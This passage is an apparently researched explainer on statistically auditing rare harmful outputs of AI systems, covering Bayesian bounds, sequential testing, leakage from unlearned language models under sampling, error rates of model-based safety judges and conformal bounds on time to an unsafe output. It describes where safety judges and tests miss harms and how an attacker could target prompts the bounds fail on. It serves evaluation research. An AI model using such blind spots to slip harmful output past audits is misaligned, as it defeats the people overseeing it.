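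The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, published its own study in July 2026. Clubic reports that it covered 50 million Waymo miles driven between 2021 and 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

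The intervals in the table account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 700 injury crashes and the reduction to 74%. Some critics cited by Infobae object that the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic braking, because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average fleet that includes old ones. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

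### What a prior belief adds

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a probability distribution for the failure rate, the *prior*, and updates it with the test data. The result is a direct probability that the system will work for a given time. They use a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which the analyst chooses. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

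((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a.

They represent complete ignorance by setting a = 1 and b = 0, which makes this probability t0/(t0 + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of another million hours after the same test, an analyst who keeps a = 1 needs b = 999,000, which means the analyst already gave the system an almost even chance of running that long before the test began.

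A similar formula works for sampled outputs. The table shows what four analysts would conclude about a model's tail probability after the same 10,000 clean outputs.

| Prior belief about the tail probability | 95% limit before the test | 95% limit after it |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.95 | 3.0 × 10^-4 |
| Small values likelier, mean 10^-3 | 3.0 × 10^-3 | 2.7 × 10^-4 |
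| Small values likelier, mean 10^-6 | 3.0 × 10^-6 | 3.0 × 10^-6 |
| Even chance of exactly 0, otherwise every value equally likely | 0.90 | 0 |

The third analyst learned almost nothing from the test. The fourth is now 99.99% sure that the model can never produce a harmful output, because most of the nonzero rates in that analyst's prior were so high that the test would have exposed them. If those rates had ranged only up to 10^-4, the same test would have left the analyst 61% sure.

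*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The analyst states only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that q is at most ε, and then uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. To support a claim that q is at most some larger value p, the most pessimistic prior puts probability θ on q = ε and the rest just above p, where a dangerous system is most likely to pass. After n clean outputs, the analyst's confidence in the claim is at least

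θ(1 − ε)^n / ( θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ).

Suppose an auditor is 90% sure, from knowing how developers built a model, that q is at most 10^-6. The auditor then needs about 83,000 clean outputs to be 95% sure that q is at most 10^-5, compared with 300,000 for the ordinary limit. An auditor who starts only 50% sure needs 327,000. When p equals ε, the formula gives θ for every n, so on the most pessimistic reading no amount of clean testing increases confidence in the original belief. The auditor still has to justify θ, and a developer's good record supports only modest values. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an analyst who starts from ignorance and sees all n past projects succeed should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten.

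### Repairing the system and testing again

Developers repair the faults they find, and the repaired system is a new one. Reliability growth models still use the earlier data, by extrapolating from the failure rates before each repair. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years.

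Later repairs also bring smaller gains, because frequent faults tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the system.

If developers keep testing and repairing a model until a test comes out clean, the ordinary limit is wrong. Suppose the model's tail probability is just above 10^-3 and the repairs have no effect. Each round of 2,995 fresh outputs has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean round in ten is 40%. Reusing prompts from earlier rounds makes this worse, because the developers have just repaired the model's answers to them.

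One solution is to divide the permitted 5% error among the rounds in advance, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. Establishing a limit of 10^-3 then requires about 3,700 clean outputs in the first round, 4,400 in the second and 6,500 in the fifth. The total chance of a false claim stays below 5% even if a repair makes the model worse, because every version has to pass its own test. Software changes cause the same problem for driverless cars. The miles Waymo drove with older software are evidence about its current software only to the extent that the updates did no harm.

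### Stopping when the count looks good

An auditor can also invalidate a limit without changing the system, by extending the test after a failure. An auditor who wants a limit of 10^-3 might test 2,995 outputs and, if one is harmful, continue to about 4,740, where one failure would be acceptable. If there are two failures by then, the auditor continues to about 6,290. If the true probability is just above 10^-3, an auditor willing to accept up to four failures makes a false claim about 12% of the time, and one who keeps extending the test indefinitely is certain to make one eventually.

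Stopping early does no harm if the auditor gives up at the first failure and claims a limit only after a run with none. If the model's true failure rate is q, a limit of 3/n is false only when the model has produced more than 3/q outputs without a failure. This has a 5% chance of happening, no matter when the auditor decides to stop.

For other tests, the simplest fix is for the auditor to choose n in advance, test that many outputs and report the Clopper–Pearson limit for the number of failures found. A *confidence sequence* instead gives a limit after every output. With 95% probability all of these limits hold at once, so the auditor may stop at any time and for any reason.

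To build one, the auditor first chooses weights for the possible values x of the tail probability. After n outputs with k failures, the auditor computes

M(q) = (weighted average of x^k (1 − x)^(n−k)) / ( q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) )

for each candidate value q. If q is the true value, M(q) behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next output always equals its current value. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, implies that such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore rejects every q for which M(q) has reached 20, and the largest remaining q is the upper limit.

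The extra freedom raises the limit only modestly if the weights suit the problem. With weights proportional to (1 − x)^9,999, which have a mean of about 10^-4, the limit after 10,000 clean outputs is 3.7 × 10^-4, compared with 3.0 × 10^-4 for a fixed plan. With one failure in 20,000 outputs, it is 3.2 × 10^-4 instead of 2.4 × 10^-4. Equal weights for all values from 0 to 1 would give a limit of 1.2 × 10^-3 after 10,000 clean outputs, about four times the fixed plan's.

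### A billion outputs a day

A language model that serves a billion outputs a day produces about 11,600 a second, so a test of any given size without a failure is equivalent to a short period of traffic.

| 95% limit | Clean outputs needed | Time to serve that many | Harmful outputs a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | a quarter of a second | 1,000,000 |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 4.3 minutes | 1,000 |
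| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 3 days | 1 |

Generating three billion outputs is feasible, unlike flying for 342,000 years, but judging them is harder. At one minute each, reading them would take 25,000 person-years of 2,000 hours, so a model has to do most of the judging, and its errors limit what can be concluded from the count. The outputs must also be independent, and the prompts must resemble the service's real traffic. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another.

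Claims about a whole period take much more testing. Keeping the chance of any harmful output in a day to 5% requires a tail probability of about 5 × 10^-11, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 58 billion clean outputs, or 58 days of traffic. The same claim about a year takes 58 years of traffic. An analyst who starts with every value of q equally likely needs less, because the Bayesian probability averages over the possible values of q. For that analyst, 19 clean days give a 95% chance that the next day will be clean.

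Testing the model and a separate filter one at a time, as the nuclear guidelines suggest, could save an auditor work, but only if typical harmful outputs can be found without sampling them from the model. If at most one output in 100,000 is harmful and the filter misses at most one harmful output in 10,000, the service releases a harmful output at most once in a billion. Establishing the first limit takes 300,000 clean outputs, and establishing the second takes 30,000 harmful outputs, all of which the filter catches. Both limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence. The 30,000 have to be typical of the harmful outputs that this model produces, because the filter may do much better on examples from elsewhere. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, collecting them from the model would take three billion draws.

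## Unlearned language models that leak under repeated sampling

A test that finds no harmful output is evidence only about outputs generated the same way. Many tests of language models generate one answer per question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, but most services sample their answers. The difference matters for models that developers have trained to forget something, because one answer that reveals the deleted information can do as much damage as many.

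### Unlearning and greedy decoding

Developers may want to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material that a model has already learned. Retraining a large model without the material is usually too expensive, so they use *machine unlearning*, which adjusts the existing model's weights. They train the model on a *forget set* of questions whose answers it should lose and a *retain set* of questions whose answers it should keep. The usual test is to prompt the model with the forget-set questions, using greedy decoding, and check whether the right answers still appear.

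*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) shows that unlearned models can pass a test that uses greedy decoding and still leak when sampled. Slides by Scholten and colleagues give the example of a model that has supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter novels. When a user asks for Harry's best friends, greedy decoding gives two wrong names, but sampling sometimes gives Ron and Hermione. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Frank" 50% of the time and with "Ron" 20% of the time, and follows "Ron" with "and Hermione" half the time. Greedy decoding never leaks, but each sampled answer has a 10% chance of leaking, and the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is 88%.

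### Four limits on leakage

Scholten and colleagues draw n independent answers to one fixed question and, as with a harm score, rate each from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak). They compute four upper confidence limits, each with a chosen error rate α.

If the score is a yes or no, the limit on the probability of a leak is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for the number of leaks found. For graded scores, the limit on the probability of leaking more than a share x is

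(share of sampled answers that score above x) + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

The mean of a score between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve of P(X > x) from x = 0 to x = 1. To get an upper limit on the mean, Scholten and colleagues raise the measured curve by a margin and add up the area under it in strips. With narrow strips, this limit is close to the sample average plus √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), which is slightly looser than Hoeffding's limit.

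To bound the standard deviation, they divide the range of scores into intervals and assume each answer lies as far from the mean as its interval and the limits on the mean allow. They then choose the shares of answers in each interval that make the spread largest within the margin. The printed formula gives no weight to answers that score exactly 0. For a model that scores 0 on half its answers and 1 on the other half, the formula's result approaches 0.35 as the sample grows, below the true standard deviation of 0.5. Counting the zeros in the lowest interval corrects this.

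Scholten and colleagues used α = 0.01 and usually 1,024 answers. If all of those answers score 0, the limits are as follows.

| Quantity | 99% upper limit after 1,024 answers that score 0 |
|---|---|
| Probability of any leak | 0.45% |
| Probability of leaking more than a share x, for every x | 4.7% |
| Mean share leaked | 5.1% |
| Standard deviation of the share leaked | about 23 percentage points |

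### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

Only the limit in the first row comes from a binomial count. The others all use the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality*. Let F(x) be the probability that an answer scores at most x, and F_n(x) the share of n independent answers that do. Then

P( F_n(x) − F(x) > ε for at least one x ) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

as long as the right-hand side is at most 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for a single threshold x. The DKW inequality gives it for all thresholds at once, so an auditor may look at the scores first and choose x afterwards.

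Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for n = 1,000 gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 points. The margin stays the same even if no answer scores above x, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit for 1,000 answers without a leak is 0.30% at 95% confidence.

The DKW margin is the same at every score, so it must be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the sampled share varies most. In samples of 1,000 answers, the share scoring above x has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points if the true share is half, but only 0.03 points if it is one in 10,000. The DKW margin is 3.9 points in both cases. Reducing it to 10^-4 takes 150 million answers, while counting leaks gives an upper limit of 10^-4 after about 30,000 answers if none of them leaks.

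An auditor of rare leaks therefore does better to fix the thresholds in advance and count the answers that score above each one. With ten thresholds, the auditor can divide the 5% error rate equally among them. If none of 1,000 answers scores above a given threshold, the upper limit on the probability of scoring above it is 0.53%, and all ten limits hold together with 95% confidence.

### What sampling revealed

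One of the models that Scholten and colleagues tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but with sampling, the 99% limit on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

A limit above 10% from 1,024 answers means that at least about 80 of them leaked, or roughly 8%. These leaks were not rare, since at a rate of 8%, 30 samples would include at least one leak 92% of the time.

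They also used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, with Phi-1.5, a small language model. The forget set in the table covers 10% of the data. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one.

| Unlearning method | Greedy score | Mean sampled score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (disrupts the model's internal representations) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
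| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| NPO with the entropy loss and temperature scaling | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Sampling did not raise the average score for any method. Greedy decoding was a fair guide to the average but gave no information about the spread, so two models with the same greedy score could leak very differently. On 100 harmful requests, greedy decoding understated how often three models that had not undergone unlearning gave toxic answers.

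All these tests used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which at each step samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The limits apply to a service with the same setting, and a service that samples from more tokens may leak more.

### Making the answers less random

The last row of the table combines two changes that Scholten and colleagues propose. The first adds a term to the training loss that lowers the *entropy* of the next-token probabilities (how evenly the probability is spread over tokens) on forget-set questions, so the model gives nearly the same answer to them every time. A smaller term with the opposite sign preserves variety on other questions. The second change sets the temperature to 0 when the model answers a question if the average probability of its most likely tokens exceeds 0.9.

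The standard deviation fell from 0.06 to 0.00, to two decimal places, with little loss of quality. With the entropy term at full strength, a standard measure of usefulness fell from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model had to forget 10% of the data, and to 0.469 when it had to forget 5%.

Making answers less random stops a user from finding a leak by asking again, but it doesn't remove the information from the model. If the model always gives the same answer and that answer contains the secret, every user who asks gets it.

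### Later tests of unlearned models

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Leak@k* that unlearned models leak under repeated sampling, but their results also cast doubt on the entropy loss. They sampled 200 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions from versions of Llama-3.2-1B, at temperature 1 and without a top-p limit. They used a separate model to classify whether each answer implied the correct one, then used these classifications to estimate the chance of at least one leak in k answers, averaged over the questions.

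| Model | Leak in one answer | At least one leak in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with the entropy loss | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

For NPO, greedy decoding gave an average leak rate of 19.0%, close to the sampled average. But the 81% of questions that looked safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers, and the other 19% leaked in only 62.4% of theirs. When token choice was restricted by setting top-p to 0.2, leakage hardly grew with the number of answers, even at temperature 1.

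The entropy loss did not help in this test. The chance of a leak tripled when the number of sampled answers rose from one to 128, but it would have barely risen if the loss had made the answers nearly deterministic. The training therefore failed to remove the randomness, possibly because Reisizadeh and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than Scholten and colleagues did. Reisizadeh and colleagues also don't mention using the temperature rule. The result shows that the method depends on how developers train the model, but not that it fails when they follow the original procedure.

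The retrained model poses the biggest problem for this kind of audit, because 16.9% of its answers counted as leaks even though it never saw the invented authors in the forget set. Some must have been lucky guesses, such as a plausible genre for a novelist, and others may have been mistakes by the model that scored the answers. Both kinds of error add up over 128 answers. A leak rate is therefore evidence of retained information only to the extent that it exceeds the rate of a model that never had the information. By that standard, there is no evidence that BLUR-NPO retained the information, although it appears to leak on more than half of the questions.

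Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples answers during training and adds any leaking answers to the forget set. Its low leakage figures come from questions used in training, so they give little evidence about other wordings of those questions. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, sample several wordings of each question as well as several answers. They also find that testing a single deterministic answer can overstate how well a model has unlearned.

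### What an imperfect judge reports

Scholten and colleagues assume a perfect judge. ROUGE-L is far from perfect because it rewards shared words whether or not the answer is right. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, an answer that gave the wrong genre for an author scored 0.8 because the rest of the sentence matched. Drawing more samples doesn't average out such an error if the model keeps giving the same answer.

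Errors that hardly matter for common harms can swamp rare ones. Let θ be the true rate of harmful outputs, f the judge's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless outputs it flags) and m its miss rate (the share of harmful outputs it passes). The audit reports a rate of

r = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs is θ = 10^-4, and the judge flags f = 0.1% of harmless outputs and misses m = 20% of harmful ones. A million outputs then include 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 80 of these and about 1,000 harmless outputs, so the audit's estimate is 0.108%, nearly 11 times the true rate. Only 7.4% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

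Solving the equation for θ gives the correction

θ = (r − f) / (1 − f − m),

which recovers 10^-4 from these numbers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which outputs people should label when they measure f and m.

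The correction requires a very accurate value of f. If f is 0.1% but the auditor uses 0.09%, the corrected rate is 2.3 × 10^-4, more than double the true rate. If the auditor uses 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative.

If an auditor labels 10,000 harmless outputs by hand and the judge flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for f is 0.048% to 0.18%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 7.5 × 10^-4, a range more than seven times the rate being estimated. Even a margin of plus or minus 10^-4 would take about 600,000 hand-labelled harmless outputs. An auditor who could read that many of the model's outputs would find about 60 harmful ones and would not need the judge.

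*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a threshold. They adjust the pass mark to allow for errors in the estimates of f and m, and prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a model stays within a chosen limit. The test remains valid with a poor judge or few human labels, but a safe model is then less likely to pass.

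The correction also fails if the judge reports nothing, because r − f is then zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case among agents that handle transactions for customers. The judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### How often model-based judges are wrong

A judge that agreed perfectly with human annotators on 100 examples could still have an error rate of 3%, which is 30 times the false-alarm rate in the example above. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with one human annotator on 95% of 100 examples and with another on 96%, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Its task was fairly easy because it compared each answer with a reference, much as a judge of unlearning does.

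High agreement between judges can also come mostly from outputs that are easy to recognize as harmless. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses. They disagreed on the other 12, a large number given that each flagged only about 20 as unsafe.

Separate error rates are more useful to an auditor. The following tests compared judges with human labels.

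| Test | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer*, models that process audio | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, answers without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| The same judge, answers that use memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, harmless prompts | 23.4% | 42.2% |

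*SARSteer* (2025) concludes from the judge's high false-alarm rate that its figures are upper bounds on the true rate of unsafe answers. This is usually right when harm is rare, because the reported rate is too low only if the judge misses more harmful outputs than it wrongly flags harmless ones, and there are few harmful outputs to miss. But the bound can be too high to be useful.

In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a majority vote of judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts (24.5%), while people considered 45 harmful (3.1%). The correction formula gives 3.3%, close to the human figure, but it would have given 7.1% if the measured false-alarm rate had been 22% instead of 23.4%.

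An auditor who measures a judge's error rates on one set of outputs and applies them to another has to assume that they stay the same, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. The second and third rows of the table are evidence against this assumption. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge in both, but the judge's false-alarm rate was almost four times as high when the tested agents could draw on stored memories. Error rates also depend on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice.

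*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. Its corresponding author, Leo Schwinn, also co-wrote the unlearning paper. People labelled 6,642 responses to attacks on four models. A first judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but the human labellers found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. On a subset with equal numbers of each, four other judges did little better than chance, including the HarmBench classifier, which Scholten and colleagues had used to score toxic answers.

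These responses were unusually hard to judge because the first judge had already removed everything it considered safe. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to audits of rare harm, where the auditor has to separate a few genuine cases from many false alarms, but not to ordinary outputs. Adding more judges helped little, since they often made the same mistakes. Attacks that drew up to 10,000 responses per request were especially likely to be counted as successes only because the judge was wrong.

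The auditor can remove the false alarms by having people read every flagged output. In the example with a true rate of 10^-4, that means reading about 1,080 outputs per million, of which 80 are harmful. Dividing those 80 by the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches gives 80 / 0.8 = 100 per million. This estimate is much less sensitive to errors in the judge's measured accuracy. Assuming a miss rate anywhere from 10% to 40% changes the estimate only from 89 to 133 per million.

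The miss rate is harder to check. The judge passed nearly 999,000 outputs, including the 20 harmful ones it missed. An auditor who reads 10,000 of these has an 82% chance of finding no harmful outputs. After finding none, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.03% of the passed outputs are harmful, which is three times the true rate for all outputs.

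## Predicting how many generations pass before an unsafe one

Scholten and colleagues drew about 1,000 answers to each question to bound the probability of a leak. A service can't do that for every new prompt it receives. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict, from the text of a prompt alone, how many outputs a language model will generate before the first unsafe one. It then adjusts the predictions so that they are too high for only a chosen share of prompts.

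### The waiting time

Let T be the position of the first unsafe output when a language model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If the draws are independent and the query risk is p, the earlier formula for exposure gives P(T ≤ k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so T has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. At a query risk of 10^-4, the first unsafe output takes 10,000 draws on average, but it has a 10% chance of appearing within about 1,050 draws and a 50% chance within about 6,900.

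Davidov and colleagues want a lower limit L for each prompt such that T is at least L with a chosen probability, usually 90%. If p were known, the best such limit would be ln(0.9) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is 1,054 for p = 10^-4. The event T ≥ L means that the first L − 1 outputs are safe. (The paper's informal description promises L safe outputs, which is one too many.)

T is still defined when the draws depend on one another, as when a chatbot's earlier attempts remain in its context. No single p describes such a process, but there is still a first unsafe output. The guarantee holds despite this dependence, as long as the auditor generates the test outputs the same way the service does.

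### Censoring

With a query risk of 10^-6, all 500 outputs are safe 99.95% of the time, and the auditor then learns only that T is above 500. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Censoring occurs in survival analysis, the study of times until an event, because some patients leave a clinical trial or are still alive when it ends.

Leaving out the censored prompts, which produced no unsafe output, makes the estimated mean waiting time far too short. If every prompt has a query risk of 10^-4 and the auditor draws 500 outputs for each, about 5% of the prompts produce an unsafe output. Their average waiting time is about 250 draws, but the true mean is 10,000. Recording T = 500 for the censored prompts also makes the estimate far too short.

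*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) shows how to turn any survival model's predictions into lower limits on survival times with a guarantee, even when some of the data are censored. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to differences in censoring between subjects. Researchers in a medical study don't control when patients drop out, so the guarantee requires a good estimate of either the censoring pattern or the survival times. But an auditor of a language model decides how many outputs to draw for each prompt and so knows the censoring probabilities exactly. Davidov and colleagues build on this advantage.

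### Conformal calibration

The procedure has three steps.

1. Draw 500 outputs for each of a set of training prompts, have a judge label them, and train a model to predict the query risk from the prompt's text. At any level τ, the predicted risk gives a limit that T should fall below with probability τ. For a predicted risk of 10^-3, the limits at τ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 are 52, 106 and 224.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and measure how often the limits fail at each τ, meaning that an unsafe output appears too early.
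3. Use the largest τ for which the measured failure rate is at most 10%, both there and at every smaller τ.

With a perfect predictor, the third step would set τ to about 0.1. If the predictor underestimates risk, more than 10% of the limits fail at that value, and calibration lowers τ until the failure rate is acceptable.

To see why this carries over to a new prompt, suppose the budget is unlimited, so the auditor observes T for each of 99 calibration prompts. The auditor finds the highest τ at which each prompt's limit still holds, and then sets τ to the tenth smallest of these 99 values. The limit for a new prompt fails only if that prompt's own highest τ is among the ten lowest of all 100. If the prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the chance of this is at most 10%.

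The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor leads to low limits that give the service little information, but the limits still hold as often as guaranteed. The theorem that Davidov and colleagues prove for limited budgets requires prompts to be drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

### Dividing the budget among prompts

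To find out whether a limit of 100 holds for a prompt, the auditor needs at most 99 outputs, however long the true waiting time is. Even so, testing every calibration prompt up to its limit may cost too much. Davidov and colleagues therefore test each prompt i with a probability π_i and skip it otherwise. A tested prompt counts 1/π_i times, so one with a 25% chance of testing stands in for four. The estimated failure rate,

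(1/n) × Σ (1/π_i), summed over the tested prompts whose limit failed,

is then correct on average, where n is the number of calibration prompts. The auditor has to choose the probabilities before seeing any outputs. Giving a prompt more draws because its first answers looked suspicious would invalidate the weights.

Large weights make the estimate erratic. The naive baseline in the paper gives each prompt a random number of draws, regardless of its text. With an average of 10 draws, a prompt has a 0.003% chance of getting the 100 needed to check a limit of 100. Each prompt that does would get a weight of about 34,000.

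The optimised method minimises the average weight within the budget by making π_i proportional to one over the square root of the test's length, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose half of the prompts need 100 draws, half need 1,600, and the budget allows an average of 250. The "basic" method in the table, also from the paper, gives every prompt the same expected number of draws where it can.

| Method | Share of short tests run | Share of long tests run | Average draws per prompt | Standard error of a 10% failure rate, 1,000 prompts |
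|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 15.6% | 175 | 1.9 points |
| Optimised | 100% | 25% | 250 | 1.5 points |
| Test everything | 100% | 100% | 850 | 0.9 points |

The basic method wastes 30% of the budget here because the short tests can't use their full allowance.

Davidov and colleagues also cap every limit at M, which keeps all weights at or below γ = M / (average budget per prompt), or 1 if that is larger. For a fixed γ, the highest possible limit is therefore proportional to the average budget per prompt.

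### The guarantee

Let α be the permitted failure rate and δ the permitted chance of an unlucky data set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the limits, a new prompt X from the same distribution satisfies

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n ).

The probability on the left covers both the choice of the new prompt and the randomness of the model's outputs. The result holds for any language model and any predictor.

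The square root is a slack term that matters in practice. In the main experiment, n is about 19,900 and γ is 2. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the slack is 4.4 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees 85.6% coverage rather than the 90% target. One step of the published proof omits a square root, but the theorem still holds. Applying Hoeffding's argument directly gives a smaller slack, √( (γ² + 2) ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), which is 2.1 points here.

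### When the limit always fails for some prompts

Coverage of 90% can mean that the limit has a 10% chance of failing for each prompt, or that it always fails for a tenth of the prompts.

Suppose 90% of a service's prompts never lead to an unsafe output, while the other 10% have a query risk of 50%. The predictor can't distinguish the two groups and gives every prompt a limit of 100. For a risky prompt, the chance that the first 99 outputs are all safe is about 10^-30. The limit fails for essentially every risky prompt and holds for all the others. Coverage is still 90%, so calibration doesn't reveal the problem, even if the risky prompts all come from people who write in one language and the limit is useless to them.

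If an attacker discovers the risky group and sends only prompts from it, coverage falls to zero. Ordinary changes in traffic can also lower coverage, which drops to 70% if risky prompts grow from 10% to 30% of the total.

Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the 90% coverage still applies to prompts singled out for their especially high or low limits. For example, a service might want to skip its safety checks on the 20% of prompts with the highest limits, but half of those limits could fail without bringing overall coverage below 90%.

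A guarantee for one prompt requires samples from that prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the usual approach with Clopper–Pearson intervals for a single prompt at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. An auditor needs 30,000 outputs from a prompt, all of them safe, to show with 95% confidence that its query risk is at most 10^-4, and therefore that a waiting-time limit of 1,054 is valid for it. The conformal limit requires only one run of the predictor and no new outputs.

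### Tests on toxic sentence completions

The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, completed each sentence from its first half. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored the completions, and those above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Half of the prompts were used to train the predictor, a tenth for validation, a fifth for calibration and a fifth for the final test. At 500 completions per prompt, the training set alone required about 25 million completions.

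Davidov and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and tried average budgets from 10 to 1,200 completions per calibration prompt, with five runs of each method. The optimised method stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little between runs. The naive method's limits failed too often at low budgets, and its coverage varied widely. The uncorrected predictor's limits were too cautious, holding more often than the 90% target. The optimised method's limits rose with the budget, eventually passing the uncorrected predictor's and matching the naive method's. The careful allocation therefore mattered mainly when the budget was small. At the largest budget, calibration took 1.8 hours on four graphics processors.

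In a simulation with known risks, 90% of prompts had a query risk between 10^-4 and 10^-3 and the rest between 10^-6 and 10^-5. The uncorrected predictor's limits failed too often here, whereas the same kind of predictor erred on the safe side with real text, so a developer can't assume in advance which way the error will go. The basic method's coverage was close to 90% except at low budgets, but it varied much more than the optimised method's. As the budget grew, the optimised limits approached the size of those from a predictor that knew the true risks.

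These experiments provide little evidence about very rare harm. With γ = 2, each limit is capped at twice the average budget, so the highest possible limit was 20 at the smallest budget and 2,400 at the largest. A prompt with a query risk of 4 × 10^-5 already meets a limit of 2,400, and a prompt with a risk of 10^-9 cannot get a higher one.

### What a service could do with the limit

Davidov and colleagues suggest using the limits to apply stricter checks to prompts where they are low, to cap how often a user may regenerate an answer, and to compare models. Ranking prompts for extra checks is the safest of these uses, because a wrong limit then leads to some unnecessary checking or leaves a prompt with the ordinary checks. Comparing two models requires the same prompts, the same judge and the same cap M, since a larger M alone raises the limits.

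A cap on regeneration is riskier. If a service let users draw up to L − 1 answers to each of a million prompts, 90% coverage would allow 100,000 of those prompts to produce at least one unsafe answer. Most users draw far fewer answers, but the guarantee does not include a figure for them. Predicting the worst outcome over a large set of queries requires a different method.

The slack term soon limits how much coverage can be requested. Even with the smaller version of the term and γ = 2, reducing the slack to 0.1 percentage points takes about nine million calibration prompts. The judge's false positives also limit how long a wait can be measured. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of completions, the first flag comes after 1,000 draws on average, even if the model never produces an unsafe output.

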